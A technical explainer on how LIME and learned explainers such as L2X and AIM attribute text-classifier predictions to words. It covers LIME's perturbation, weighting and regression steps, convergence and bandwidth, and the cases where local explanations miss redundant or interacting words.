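# Local and global information in explanations of text classifiers: what LIME can miss, and what learned explainers add

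## What does it mean for an explanation to be local or to use global information?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, different news topics, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose parameters don't directly show why a text was assigned to its class. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to explain these decisions. Many of its methods treat the classifier as a black-box model, meaning they feed it inputs and record its outputs without looking inside. They usually produce a feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input (here, each word) by how much it contributed to one prediction. Other methods perform instance-wise feature selection, which returns a short list of words without scores.

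Take the six-word review "Long film, dull plot, superb acting", and an invented classifier that computes the probability that a review is positive by the rule

$$f = 0.5 + 0.4\,[\text{superb}] - 0.2\,[\text{dull}] - 0.2\,[\text{awful}] - 0.1\,[\text{long and awful}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the text contains the word or words inside it, and 0 otherwise. (Real classifiers have no rule that anyone can read off like this, which is why they need explaining.) The review gets 0.7. Without "superb" it would get 0.3, and without "dull" 0.9; deleting any one of the other four words changes nothing. A correct attribution therefore gives +0.4 to "superb", −0.2 to "dull" and zero to the rest.

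Two kinds of methods estimate such scores when nobody knows the rule. A per-instance explainer makes many perturbations of one text (altered copies, usually with some words deleted) and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a surrogate to the outputs, a simple and usually linear model whose coefficients serve as the word scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known example. A learned explainer is a network trained once, on many texts, to choose the words that best account for the classifier's output. It then explains any new text in a single pass.

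*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, a learned explainer. The paper says that its framework "globally learns a local explainer" and therefore takes the distribution of inputs into account. *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) argues that LIME, by contrast, "cannot take advantage of the global information from the entire dataset" because it trains a separate explainer for every input. Whether this is a serious limitation depends on what "global" means, and the literature uses the word in at least four senses.

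### Four uses of the word "global"

The term "global explanation" usually means a description of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while "local explanation" means a description of a single prediction. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its descendants, uses the terms this way. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for newer language models and adds a further category for the study of a model's internal mechanisms. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the terms formally. A simple model is a local explanation at an input x* if it approximates the classifier well on a ball of radius r around x*, and a global explanation if it does so on the whole region where people intend to use the classifier. Under this definition, an explanation can be more or less local, because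 a large enough ball covers the whole region.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, work with sets of features and make the relation between the two exact. The local relevance of a set K for an input x is the probability that a random input z, which agrees with x on K, receives the same label:

$$\mathbb{P}_{z}\left[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_K=x_K\right]$$

The global relevance of K is the average of this quantity over random inputs x. Suppose, in the film example, that "superb", "dull" and "awful" each occur in a quarter of all reviews, independently of one another, and that the label is positive when the probability exceeds 0.5. A review containing "superb" is then positive unless it also contains both "dull" and "awful", so the local relevance of "superb" for our review is 15/16 (about 0.94). For "dull" it is 3/16 (about 0.19), because most reviews with that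 word are negative and ours is positive. Averaged over all reviews, the relevance of "superb" is 0.97 and that of "dull" is 0.64. Fixing no word at all also gives 0.64, so fixing "dull" adds almost nothing on average. The average also doesn't show that "dull" counted against the positive label in this review.

Koriche and Bounia report that the global problem is easier than the local one in their setting, where features are independent. Finding the best small set for one input is intractable for neural networks. Their algorithm for the global problem, with high probability, finds a set within a chosen margin of the best one. For a fixed set size and margin, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

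A feature can also be called "global" if the model relies on it across many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues measure a word's global importance by adding up its absolute weights over the explanations of many texts and taking the square root. A word with weight 0.4 in each of four reviews scores √1.6, about 1.26, compared with 0.63 for a word with that weight in only one review. Such totals are a poor guide to individual predictions. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compared two ways of pooling local attributions for a detector of machine-written dialogue. Pooling them separately for each type of dialogue act gave lists that fitted individual predictions better than pooling them all together, in every combination of dataset, class and pooling formula.

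In the claim about L2X and LIME, "global" describes how an explainer is trained. The explainer is fitted using other inputs, but its output is still about one prediction. Vo and colleagues state explicitly that they select features for a single input and do not produce explanations of a dataset.

Global information can also mean context from the whole document. The network that Chen and colleagues built to explain film reviews has a "local component", made of convolutions three words wide, and a "global component", which pools the strongest responses from anywhere in the review. Both components use only the review being explained. LIME also uses such context, because the classifier receives each perturbed review as a whole and its output reflects whatever context the deletions have left.

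LIME's explanations can also reflect the dataset, because LIME queries a classifier that learned from thousands of texts. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of a single post included the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. LIME found it without using any other post. So the criticism by Vo and colleagues correctly describes how LIME fits its surrogate, but it does not follow that LIME's explanations leave out what the classifier learned from the dataset.

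### When a word is missing from an explanation

Suppose an analyst knows that a classifier relies on a certain word in thousands of reviews, but the word is missing from the explanation of one of them. This can happen in three ways, which should be judged differently.

The word may be absent from the text. "Awful" matters a good deal to the invented classifier, but our review does not contain it. LIME's perturbations only keep or drop words that the text already has, so "awful" can get no score. Its absence is part of the reason for the prediction, since adding it would lower the probability from 0.7 to 0.4 and turn the review negative. But the same is true of every other damning word in the language, and a list of them would not be an explanation of this review in particular. L2X does not include absent words either, because it chooses only among the words of the text it is explaining, however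 many other texts it has learned from.

Whether a feature is present in a text can by itself explain a good part of the gap between local and global scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the two kinds of score on 100 sentences, using features extracted from a neural network by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks internal activity into separate components). Local scores were much better at picking out the features that mattered in each sentence, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence. Local scores were still better at telling whether a feature pushed the output up or down. These are internal features rather than words, so the parallel is loose, but the result suggests some caution about interpreting a mismatch between global and local rankings as a failure to find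 something.

A word may also be present in the text without affecting the prediction. Our review contains "long", but the classifier uses that word only when "awful" is also present. Deleting "long" makes no difference, whichever other words are also deleted, so a score of zero is correct. As Ribeiro and colleagues wrote, "features that are globally important may not be important in the local context". But whether a word has an effect depends on which alterations one considers. If we replace "superb" with "awful", the probability falls to 0, and deleting "long" from that new text raises it to 0.1. An explainer that swaps words as well as deleting them would find an effect. The two explainers would differ in which texts they count as neighbours of the review, but both calculations would be correct.

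A word may also be in the review and affect the prediction, yet be missing from the explanation. If an explanation of our review lists "superb" and "plot", it omits a word whose deletion changes the probability by 0.2 and includes "plot", whose deletion doesn't change it. (An explanation that lists only "superb" is not an error if the user asked for one word, because "superb" has the strongest effect.) Of these situations, only this omission is plainly an error, whatever one expects of a local explanation, so it is the one that bears on the claim. If learned explainers are better at finding what a model uses, they should omit fewer such words. Listing more words that the model uses in other reviews would not show that they have this advantage.

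### What other texts can supply

Other texts might help an explainer by improving its estimate of the same quantity or by changing which quantity it estimates. Arguments about "global information" often confuse the two.

The first possibility arises because per-instance explainers work from samples. Our review has six words and hence 64 possible versions with words deleted, few enough to try them all. A review with 100 different words has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. LIME draws some thousands of these, and another draw can yield another explanation. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), a study of cancer pathology reports, found that LIME needed about 50,000 perturbations per report before repeated runs agreed, which raised the computing time from seconds to minutes. Instability of this kind is one of the five recurring complaints that Knab and colleagues collect in their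 survey. (Another is that the perturbations may represent the surroundings of the input badly, so that the explanation is not local enough, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint by Vo and colleagues.)

An explainer trained on a thousand reviews containing "superb" does not have to estimate the word's importance from scratch, using noisy samples, for each new review. Vo and colleagues have this sort of benefit in mind when they say that two similar inputs should have similar explanations. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but whether it holds depends on the classifier. If we add the word "awful" to our review, "long", which had no effect before, now has an effect of −0.1. The two texts are nearly identical but their correct explanations differ, so an explainer that carried its scores over from one to the other would be wrong about one of them. More computing time can also provide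 the same benefit without other texts. If we run the classifier on all 64 versions of our review, the attribution is exact and information from other texts cannot improve it.

A change of quantity is another matter. Everything depends on what it means to "remove" a word. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 explanation methods by how they do this. Write x_S for the words that the explainer keeps. One option is to give the classifier those words and put some fixed filler r in place of the others; for text, deletion comes to much the same thing. Another is to average the classifier's output over realistic texts that share the kept words:

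$$F(x_S)=f(x_S,\,r)\qquad\text{or}\qquad F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

LIME for text follows the first option. Covert and colleagues classify L2X as aiming at the second. A single text is not enough to compute, or even approximate, the average that the second option requires.

The results can differ sharply. If we keep only the word "acting" from our review, the classifier returns 0.5, its starting value, because its rule has no term for "acting". But words in real reviews are not independent. If half of the reviews that mention "acting" also contain "superb", and hardly any contain "dull" or "awful", the average output over those reviews is about 0.7. By this measure "acting" is evidence for a positive prediction, and an explainer based on this average may well select it.

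Whether the credit given to "acting" is correct depends on what the user wants to know. Someone auditing the classifier's rule would call it false, since the word merely appeared alongside "superb", while someone who wants to know what the word reveals about the likely output would call it correct. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over realistic texts is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the ordinary axioms of probability, though they also cite researchers who see benefits in ignoring the dependence between features. Drawing more perturbations won't resolve the disagreement, because LIME's result for "acting" stays at 0.5 however many it draws.

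A learned explainer can offer either kind of help without the other. L2X has two networks. The selector chooses words and carries what it has learned about choosing from one text to the next. The approximator learns to predict the classifier's output from the chosen words alone, which introduces the average over other texts. So if L2X picks out "acting" and LIME does not, both may well be right. Vo and colleagues instead fit the word scores of their method, AIM, to the classifier's actual outputs on texts with some words blanked out. AIM's scores therefore measure nearly the same thing as LIME's, and the other texts serve mainly to improve them.

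## How does LIME explain a text?

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as a general recipe. Given a classifier f and an input x, it looks within a family G of simple models for the one that minimises

$$\text{misfit}_{\pi_x}(g,f)+\text{complexity}(g)$$

The misfit measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f on the perturbations, with weights π_x that give more influence to perturbations closer to x. The second term penalises complicated surrogates. These terms leave most of the decisions open, and many people use the public software's default settings. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, described the default procedure for text as of October 2020 and derived mathematically what it computes. Knab and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025, so these defaults have probably shaped many published explanations.

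### The algorithm step by step

LIME first lists the d distinct words in the text, counting a repeated word once. For example, "Long film, dull plot, superb acting" has d = 6.

LIME then makes perturbations of the text, 5,000 by default. For each one, it draws a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely, then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. With s = 2 it might pick "plot" and "superb", which leaves "Long film, dull acting". It records each perturbation as a list z of d ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that remains. The results rarely read like sentences. The tutorial *black box text classifiers* for eli5, another implementation of LIME, prints a perturbed post that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can".

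The classifier then returns a probability for every perturbation. If there are several classes, LIME explains each of them separately. This step takes most of the computing time, which depends on the classifier rather than the size of any dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop for 5,000 perturbations and a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. In *LIPEx*, Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) explained the predictions of BERT, a neural language model from 2018, for all classes. On a single graphics card, this took 15 seconds per short message and 113 seconds per newsgroup post, with posts averaging 441 words.

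Next, LIME gives each perturbation a weight. It measures the cosine distance between z and the list for the full text, which consists only of ones. This distance equals 1 − √(1 − s/d), so it depends only on how many words LIME has deleted and not on which ones. The weight is

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The number ν is called the bandwidth. A small ν means that only light deletions count, while a large ν means that heavy deletions count nearly as much. The default is 0.25. (The software shows it as 25, because it multiplies distances by 100.)

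Four of the possible perturbations of the film review would look like this, with the invented classifier from the previous section:

| Perturbation | Words deleted | Classifier's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film, plot, superb acting | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Long film, dull acting | 2 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| film, superb acting | 3 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| dull | 5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Finally, LIME fits the surrogate by weighted ridge regression. It chooses an intercept β₀ and one coefficient β_j per word so as to minimise

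$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

where y_i is the classifier's output for perturbation i. The second sum discourages large coefficients. With λ = 1, the default, it hardly matters, since the first sum has 5,000 terms and most reviews have only a few dozen distinct words.

The user sees the largest coefficients. The LIME explainer in the dianna software package uses ten words by default. Implementations differ in how they pick the words. Ribeiro and colleagues originally chose them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and then refitted the remaining coefficients by least squares. Zhu and colleagues describe a procedure that adds words one at a time, choosing the word that most improves the fit at each step. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection step out of their analysis, so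 their results apply to the full set of coefficients.

For the film review, the regression finds the correct word weights. The review does not contain "awful", so on its perturbations the classifier's rule reduces to 0.5 plus 0.4 for "superb" minus 0.2 for "dull". A linear surrogate can fit this rule perfectly. The penalty shifts the coefficients by less than 0.01, and the random choice of perturbations makes practically no difference because the surrogate can fit them all. Sampling noise becomes a problem only when words interact or the classifier is nonlinear in some other way.

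### How local is the neighbourhood?

At the default bandwidth, a perturbation that has lost 10% of its words has a weight of about 0.98. The weight is 0.50 when half the words are gone and 0.02 when 90% are gone. Heavy deletions are also common, because LIME chooses how many words to delete uniformly at random. In a long text, perturbations that have lost more than half their words carry about 18% of the total weight, almost as much as the 20% carried by those that have lost less than a tenth. The weighted average share of words deleted is 30%.

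LIME rarely deletes just one word and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, although that is the simplest experiment. Of 5,000 perturbations of a review with 100 distinct words, about 50 lack just one word. Any particular word is therefore the only deletion in 0.5 perturbations on average, and often in none. LIME instead estimates the word's effect from perturbations that also lack other words, often dozens of them.

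So the neighbourhood is wide, but it contains only fragments of one text. (Whether other ways of altering the text would do better is the subject of a later section.)

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the distant perturbations matter. They had developed LIPEx, a method related to LIME that explains all classes at once. They ran LIME with its usual 5,000 perturbations, then again with the same candidate words but only the perturbations within a certain angle of the full text. A 45-degree limit allows perturbations missing up to half the text's words, a 22.5-degree limit up to about 15%, and an 11.25-degree limit up to about 4%. For 100 texts, they compared the top words from each restricted run with those from the full run. The overlap fell rapidly as the angle shrank, and they concluded that perturbations very far from the text significantly influence which words LIME reports.

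This is expected given the weights above, but the narrower angles also left LIME with fewer perturbations (2,383, then 659, then 138). The number of perturbations seems to matter in its own right. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues cut it from 5,000 to 1,000 without restricting the distance. Deleting LIME's top word from newsgroup posts then changed BERT's predicted class in 73% of cases, down from 78%. This is a modest difference, since the 78% varied by about 3 points between rounds. Comparing the 138 nearest perturbations with 138 drawn from the whole range would separate the effects of distance and number. The experiment with narrower angles supports the claim that LIME's top words are sensitive to distant perturbations, but it probably overstates how sensitive they are.

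### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients approach a fixed vector as the number of perturbations grows. This limit depends on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth, but not on which perturbations LIME happened to draw. They give an exact formula for it, which becomes much simpler if the text is long and the bandwidth is so large that all perturbations count equally:

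$$\beta_j\approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f\mid w_j\text{ kept}\right]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\left[f\mid w_k\text{ kept}\right]\right)$$

The first term is the classifier's average output over random fragments that contain word j. The second is the same average for a typical word of the text. A word therefore gets a high coefficient if the classifier gives higher outputs, on average, to fragments containing it than to fragments containing other words.

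As a check, take a classifier that outputs 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise. The first average is 1. The second is about 2/3, because a fragment that contains one word also contains any other given word about two thirds of the time. The coefficient is 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, as it should be. These averages resemble the ones L2X is meant to estimate, since both condition on a word being present, but LIME averages over fragments of one review, while L2X averages over other reviews.

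The limit is also linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of two other classifiers' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees, apart from sampling noise. Studying simple models can therefore help us understand something about how LIME behaves on complicated ones.

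Linear text classifiers are one such case. Those that Mardaoui and Garreau consider do not work with raw words but with TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere:

$$\phi_j=\frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

Here m_j is the number of times word j occurs in the text, N is the number of documents in the corpus, and N_j is the number of those that contain the word. If the classifier multiplies each φ_j by a weight a_j and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient for word j is approximately

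$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,a_j\,\phi_j$$

If "superb" has a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3, LIME gives it a coefficient of about 0.82. This is more than the product of the two, 0.6, because the denominator of φ_j covers the whole text. When LIME deletes other words, the denominator shrinks and the TF-IDF value of "superb" rises. The approximation assumes a very large bandwidth and a text that no single word dominates. It matched experiments at the default bandwidth but overestimated the coefficients at a bandwidth of 0.05.

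A word's rarity in the corpus therefore affects its LIME coefficient through the classifier, much as the word "Posting" appeared in the newsgroup example.

The other simple case is a small decision tree. Mardaoui and Garreau used a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output, because the remaining two still satisfy the rule. Yet for a long review at the default settings, their formulas imply a coefficient of roughly 0.6 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two. LIME can detect these words because many of its perturbations lack two or three of them. Over 100 runs on a real review with 35 distinct words, the three words received high coefficients and the others received coefficients close to zero.

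The wide neighbourhood helps here. If LIME counted only the samples with the fewest words deleted, all three coefficients would shrink towards zero, and the explanation would leave out everything the rule uses.

Ribeiro and colleagues had found something similar by experiment. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted each model to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words a correct explanation should contain. LIME recovered over 90% of these words on average. A simpler method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, since removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The conditions favoured LIME, however, because the researchers used 15,000 perturbations instead of 5,000, tuned LIME's settings, and tested models far simpler than a modern neural network.

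The theory only partly rules out the opposite error, which is giving credit to a word that the classifier ignores. Earlier work had proved that a version of LIME for tabular data gives unused features a coefficient of exactly zero in the limit. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, but they showed that for rules like the one about "food", and with a large bandwidth, the coefficients of unused words shrink in proportion to 1/d as texts get longer.

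### Are 5,000 perturbations enough?

A limit is useful only if LIME gets close to it. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients lie within a distance ε of the limit, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if the number of perturbations n is at least of the order of

$$\max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\;M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\cdot\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

M is the largest output the classifier can give, which is 1 for a probability. For a review with 30 distinct words and the default bandwidth, d⁹ is about 2 × 10¹³ and e^(10/ν²) is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Their product is about 6 × 10⁸², before counting the other factors. But such a review has only 2³⁰ versions, about a billion, and we could calculate the limit exactly by running the classifier on all of them. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that 5,000 perturbations are enough.

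The number is so large because the proof uses a very loose upper bound on how strongly the regression can magnify sampling errors. In deriving it, Mardaoui and Garreau repeatedly replace the weights by the smallest possible weight, that of a text with every word deleted. At the default bandwidth this is 0.0003, while the actual average is about 0.5. The resulting bound is 70 d^(3/2) e^(5/(2ν²)), or about 3 × 10²¹ for 30 words, whereas calculating the magnification directly from their formulas gives about 30. The formula for the required sample size then raises the bound to the fourth power. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on d could be improved.

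Their experiments are more encouraging. With only 50 perturbations, the coefficients varied greatly from run to run, but with 5,000 they stayed close to the predicted values. Going from a review with 29 distinct words to one with 52 made no visible difference. But these experiments used small trees and linear models on short restaurant and shop reviews. In the study of cancer pathology reports mentioned earlier, repeated runs agreed only at about 50,000 perturbations. It is safest to run LIME several times on the same text and check whether the explanations agree.

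Fitting a local surrogate does not in itself lead to the enormous exponents. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a variant of LIME for continuous data, which adds random noise to the input instead of deleting parts of it. With everything else held fixed, the paper's bound on the number of perturbations needed for convergence grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In the experiments, the method converged with far fewer perturbations than even this bound requires.

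### The choice of bandwidth

More perturbations bring LIME closer to its limit, but the limit changes with the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one review for a range of bandwidths. The coefficient was negative at bandwidths around 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default. At a bandwidth of 0.1, a perturbation with half its words deleted has a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.50 at the default, so the two settings rely on quite different perturbations.

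An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a word lowers the classifier's output by 0.1 when a certain second word is present, and raises it by 0.3 when the second word is absent. Both words occur in a long review. LIME's coefficient for the first word is then a weighted average of −0.1 and +0.3. From the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau, one can calculate that the case with the second word present gets about 80% of the weight at a bandwidth of 0.1, and about 63% at the default. The coefficients are

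$$0.80\times(-0.1)+0.20\times 0.3=-0.02\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.63\times(-0.1)+0.37\times 0.3\approx+0.05$$

Sampling noise does not cause this, since both numbers are limits. Neither equals −0.1, the word's effect in the review as written.

Some explanations are less sensitive to the bandwidth. In the example with "food", the three words kept the same order at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. But according to the eli5 documentation, neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. To check whether a word helped or hurt the prediction in a particular review, a user can delete that word alone and rerun the classifier.

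## Which features can LIME miss?

LIME can leave a word out of an explanation for at least five reasons. The text may not contain the word. Other words may supply the same evidence, so each counts for little. The word's effect may depend on other words in ways that a linear surrogate can't express. LIME may have drawn too few perturbations to detect a small effect. Finally, the classifier may react differently to fragments than to whole texts. Other texts would help with some of these problems, but for others LIME could do just as well by making better use of the one text it has.

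### Words that the text does not contain

LIME can't score a word that isn't in the text, such as "awful" in the film review, so even a correct explanation can leave out something useful. Under the rule about "food" that Mardaoui and Garreau used, a review also gets an output of 1 if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with those two words but not "food", LIME's explanation will be right about every fragment of the review, but the user won't learn that "food" alone would have been enough for an output of 1.

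The omission is more serious when the absence is the whole reason for the prediction. Suppose a company's classifier labels a support request "incomplete" whenever it lacks an order number. Deleting words from such a request never adds an order number, so the classifier gives every perturbation the same output and every coefficient is zero. The user can at least infer from the zeros that the reason is not any of the words in the request.

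An explainer with access to other requests could find that most of them contain an order number, then insert one and check whether the label changes. But training an explainer on many texts does not by itself make it add words. AIM, the method of Vo and colleagues, learns from a whole dataset, yet its perturbations only blank out words in the text it is explaining.

### Redundant evidence

Suppose a long review contains ten words like "superb" and "wonderful", any one of which is enough for a positive classification. Deleting one of them doesn't change the classification, because nine are left. We can derive how much credit LIME gives each word in a few lines from Mardaoui and Garreau's description of the algorithm, although they don't work out this case themselves.

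Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains at least one of m particular words, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the text is long and all perturbations have equal weight. Each perturbation keeps a share t of the words. LIME draws t uniformly between 0 and 1, and any given word survives with probability t.

One of the m words makes a difference only in perturbations that lack the other m − 1, and the probability of this is (1 − t)^(m−1). The regression averages this effect over the different values of t. It has to compare perturbations that keep the word with perturbations that lack it, and it finds plenty of both only when t is near the middle of its range, so each t has a weight of t(1 − t). The factor 6 makes these weights add up to 1:

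$$\beta=6\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,(1-t)^{m-1}\,dt=\frac{6}{(m+1)(m+2)}$$

This is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two words and about 0.045 for ten.

If a classifier instead outputs 1 only when all m words are present, each word makes a difference only when the other m − 1 are there. This happens with probability t^(m−1), and the integral has the same value. With equal weights, LIME therefore gives ten words the same scores whether each is sufficient or each is necessary. Deleting one word at a time distinguishes the two cases, because it gives each word a score of 0 when each is sufficient (if m is more than 1) and 1 when each is necessary.

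LIME's default weights also separate the two cases, though at the expense of redundant words. A redundant word reveals its effect only after heavy deletions, and these count for less at the default bandwidth. The same integral with the default weights gives the following coefficients for long texts:

| Number of words m | Equal weights, either rule | Default weights, any one word is enough | Default weights, all m words are needed |
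|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

LIME can detect redundant words, which the one-word-at-a-time check misses, but their scores may be very small. At the default settings, the ten words' scores add up to about 0.07, although deleting all ten changes the output by 1. If some unrelated word also had an effect of 0.02 on the output, it would come first in the explanation.

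In a review that contains only one of the ten words, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1. An explainer trained on such reviews would learn that the classifier uses the word. It is less clear whether the explainer should then list the word for a review that also contains the other nine, since removing it would not change the classifier's output.

Some per-instance explainers are designed to drop redundant words. Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for the shortest set of words that, when kept, preserves the prediction in at least 95% of perturbations. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared Anchors with LIME on simple sentiment classifiers whose workings they knew. One classifier gave a positive label if a review contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". For a review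 with all three words, LIME gave each a positive score, with the highest for "good". Anchors returned only "good" in each of 100 runs, as it did for a classifier that looked only for "good". Anchors also leaves out evidence against the prediction. For a classifier that gave "good" a weight of +5 and "love" a weight of −1, LIME reported both words and Anchors reported only "good".

Anchors can also omit a word that the classifier depends on. For a rule that required both "very" and "good", the explanation included "very" when the review used it four times, but usually not when the review used it five times. This happens because Anchors deletes each occurrence separately, with probability 1/2. All four occurrences disappear in 1 of 16 perturbations, which is more than the 5% of failures that Anchors allows. All five disappear in only 1 of 32, so the explanation can stay within that limit without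 listing the word. LIME deletes all occurrences together and does not have this problem.

Lopardo and Garreau also used logistic models, for which the true ranking of words is known. They compared the true top words with the words in each explanation, dividing the number of words in both lists by the number in either. On three collections of reviews, LIME scored between 0.94 and 0.96, while Anchors scored 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22. This test favors LIME, because Anchors searches for a sufficient set of words rather than the most important ones, and because logistic models are among the easiest for a linear surrogate to imitate. Still, the results show that a purely local method can find nearly all the important words when the model is simple enough.

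### Interactions that a linear surrogate cannot express

A linear surrogate adds up one score for each word that a perturbation keeps. For example, a classifier might output 1 if a text contains both "not" and "bad" or neither, and 0 if it contains only one. This is a crude model of negation, in which either word alone is unfavourable ("not" as in "not good"). In a long review containing "not bad", deleting either word changes the output from 1 to 0. But many perturbations already lack one of the words, and deleting the other from these changes the output from 0 to 1. If all perturbations are weighted equally, these effects cancel and both words get a coefficient of zero, however many perturbations are drawn. With the weights from LIME's default bandwidth, each coefficient is roughly a quarter of the word's effect on the full review.

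The cause is the form of the surrogate, not a lack of data. Perturbations of this review include all four combinations of the two words, and a surrogate with an extra term for the pair would fit them perfectly. But it is hard to know which pairs to include. A text with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, so a surrogate with a term for each pair, a term for each word and an intercept has 5,051 coefficients. LIME's 5,000 perturbations can't determine that many. Including a term for each triple would add another 161,700 coefficients.

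*SPEX* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter. Using techniques from coding theory, it can search for interactions among more than 1,000 features. On a sentiment dataset and two question-answering datasets, it gave more faithful explanations and recovered more interactions than other methods. The method can fail when there are many interactions and none of them dominate. The paper also notes that long lists of interactions are slow to read.

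Training on other texts does not solve the problem either, unless the explainer can also represent interactions. AIM learns its word scores from the whole dataset, but for each text it still combines them in a linear model. (It passes the totals through a function that turns them into probabilities, which doesn't help with the "not bad" rule.)

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, examined a related kind of interaction, although on tables of numbers and not on text. One of their models has six independent variables, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and computes

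$$f=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0\end{cases}$$

Here X₆ is a control-flow feature, meaning it decides which other features the model uses. Amoukou and Brunel left X₆ out of the scoring and checked, for each data point, whether an explainer's top variables were the two the model had added up. LIME got 53% right, while choosing two of the first four variables at random would give 50%. On two more complicated models of the same kind, LIME got 43% and 44%.

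Information from other data contributed to LIME's error here, so the error is not explained by LIME looking at only one data point. LIME for tables, unlike LIME for text, draws replacement values from the distribution of each variable in the dataset. Many of its samples therefore have the opposite sign of X₆ and follow the other formula. The surrogate averages the two formulas, so variables that the model ignored at this point receive credit.

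Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, estimates how much the prediction for each data point gets worse without each variable. It then groups points with similar results and explains each point by the average of its group. R-LOCO identified 97%, 86% and 67% of the relevant variables on the three models. When the researchers supplied the correct groups, the figures rose to 100%, 100% and 94%, so most of the errors came from the grouping. These models consist of separate regions with a different formula in each, which favours a method that looks for regions. The basic version of R-LOCO also fails on some models of this type, such as one that outputs X₂ or −X₂ depending on the sign of X₁, because the importance scores are then the same in both regions. Using R-LOCO on text would also take a lot of computation, because it needs a prediction model without each feature in turn, and a text classifier's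 vocabulary runs to thousands of words.

LIME should do better on text than it did on Amoukou and Brunel's tables, though it will assign some effect to words that the classifier did not use. Suppose a classifier uses one pair of words when a switch word is present and another pair when it is missing. If the text lacks the switch word, LIME never inserts it, so the surrogate is fitted only to the formula that applies and scores all four words correctly. If the text contains the switch word, LIME deletes it from many of the perturbations. In a long text at the default settings, LIME then assigns the words in use 63% of their effect and the unused pair 37% of the effect it would have without the switch word. LIME still ranks the right pair first unless the unused words have an effect more than 1.7 times as strong.

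A user can check for this sort of misfit by measuring R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate explains. *LAMP* (2025) uses R² to assess linear surrogates of language models, and reports similar values for its own method and for LIME. In the example of the ten redundant words, with equal weights, R² is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for two redundant words and 1 for a single word. Even 0.25 is misleadingly high, because more than four fifths of it arises because longer fragments are more likely to contain one of the ten words. A low R² is therefore a useful warning, but a moderate one does not show that LIME has found the right words.

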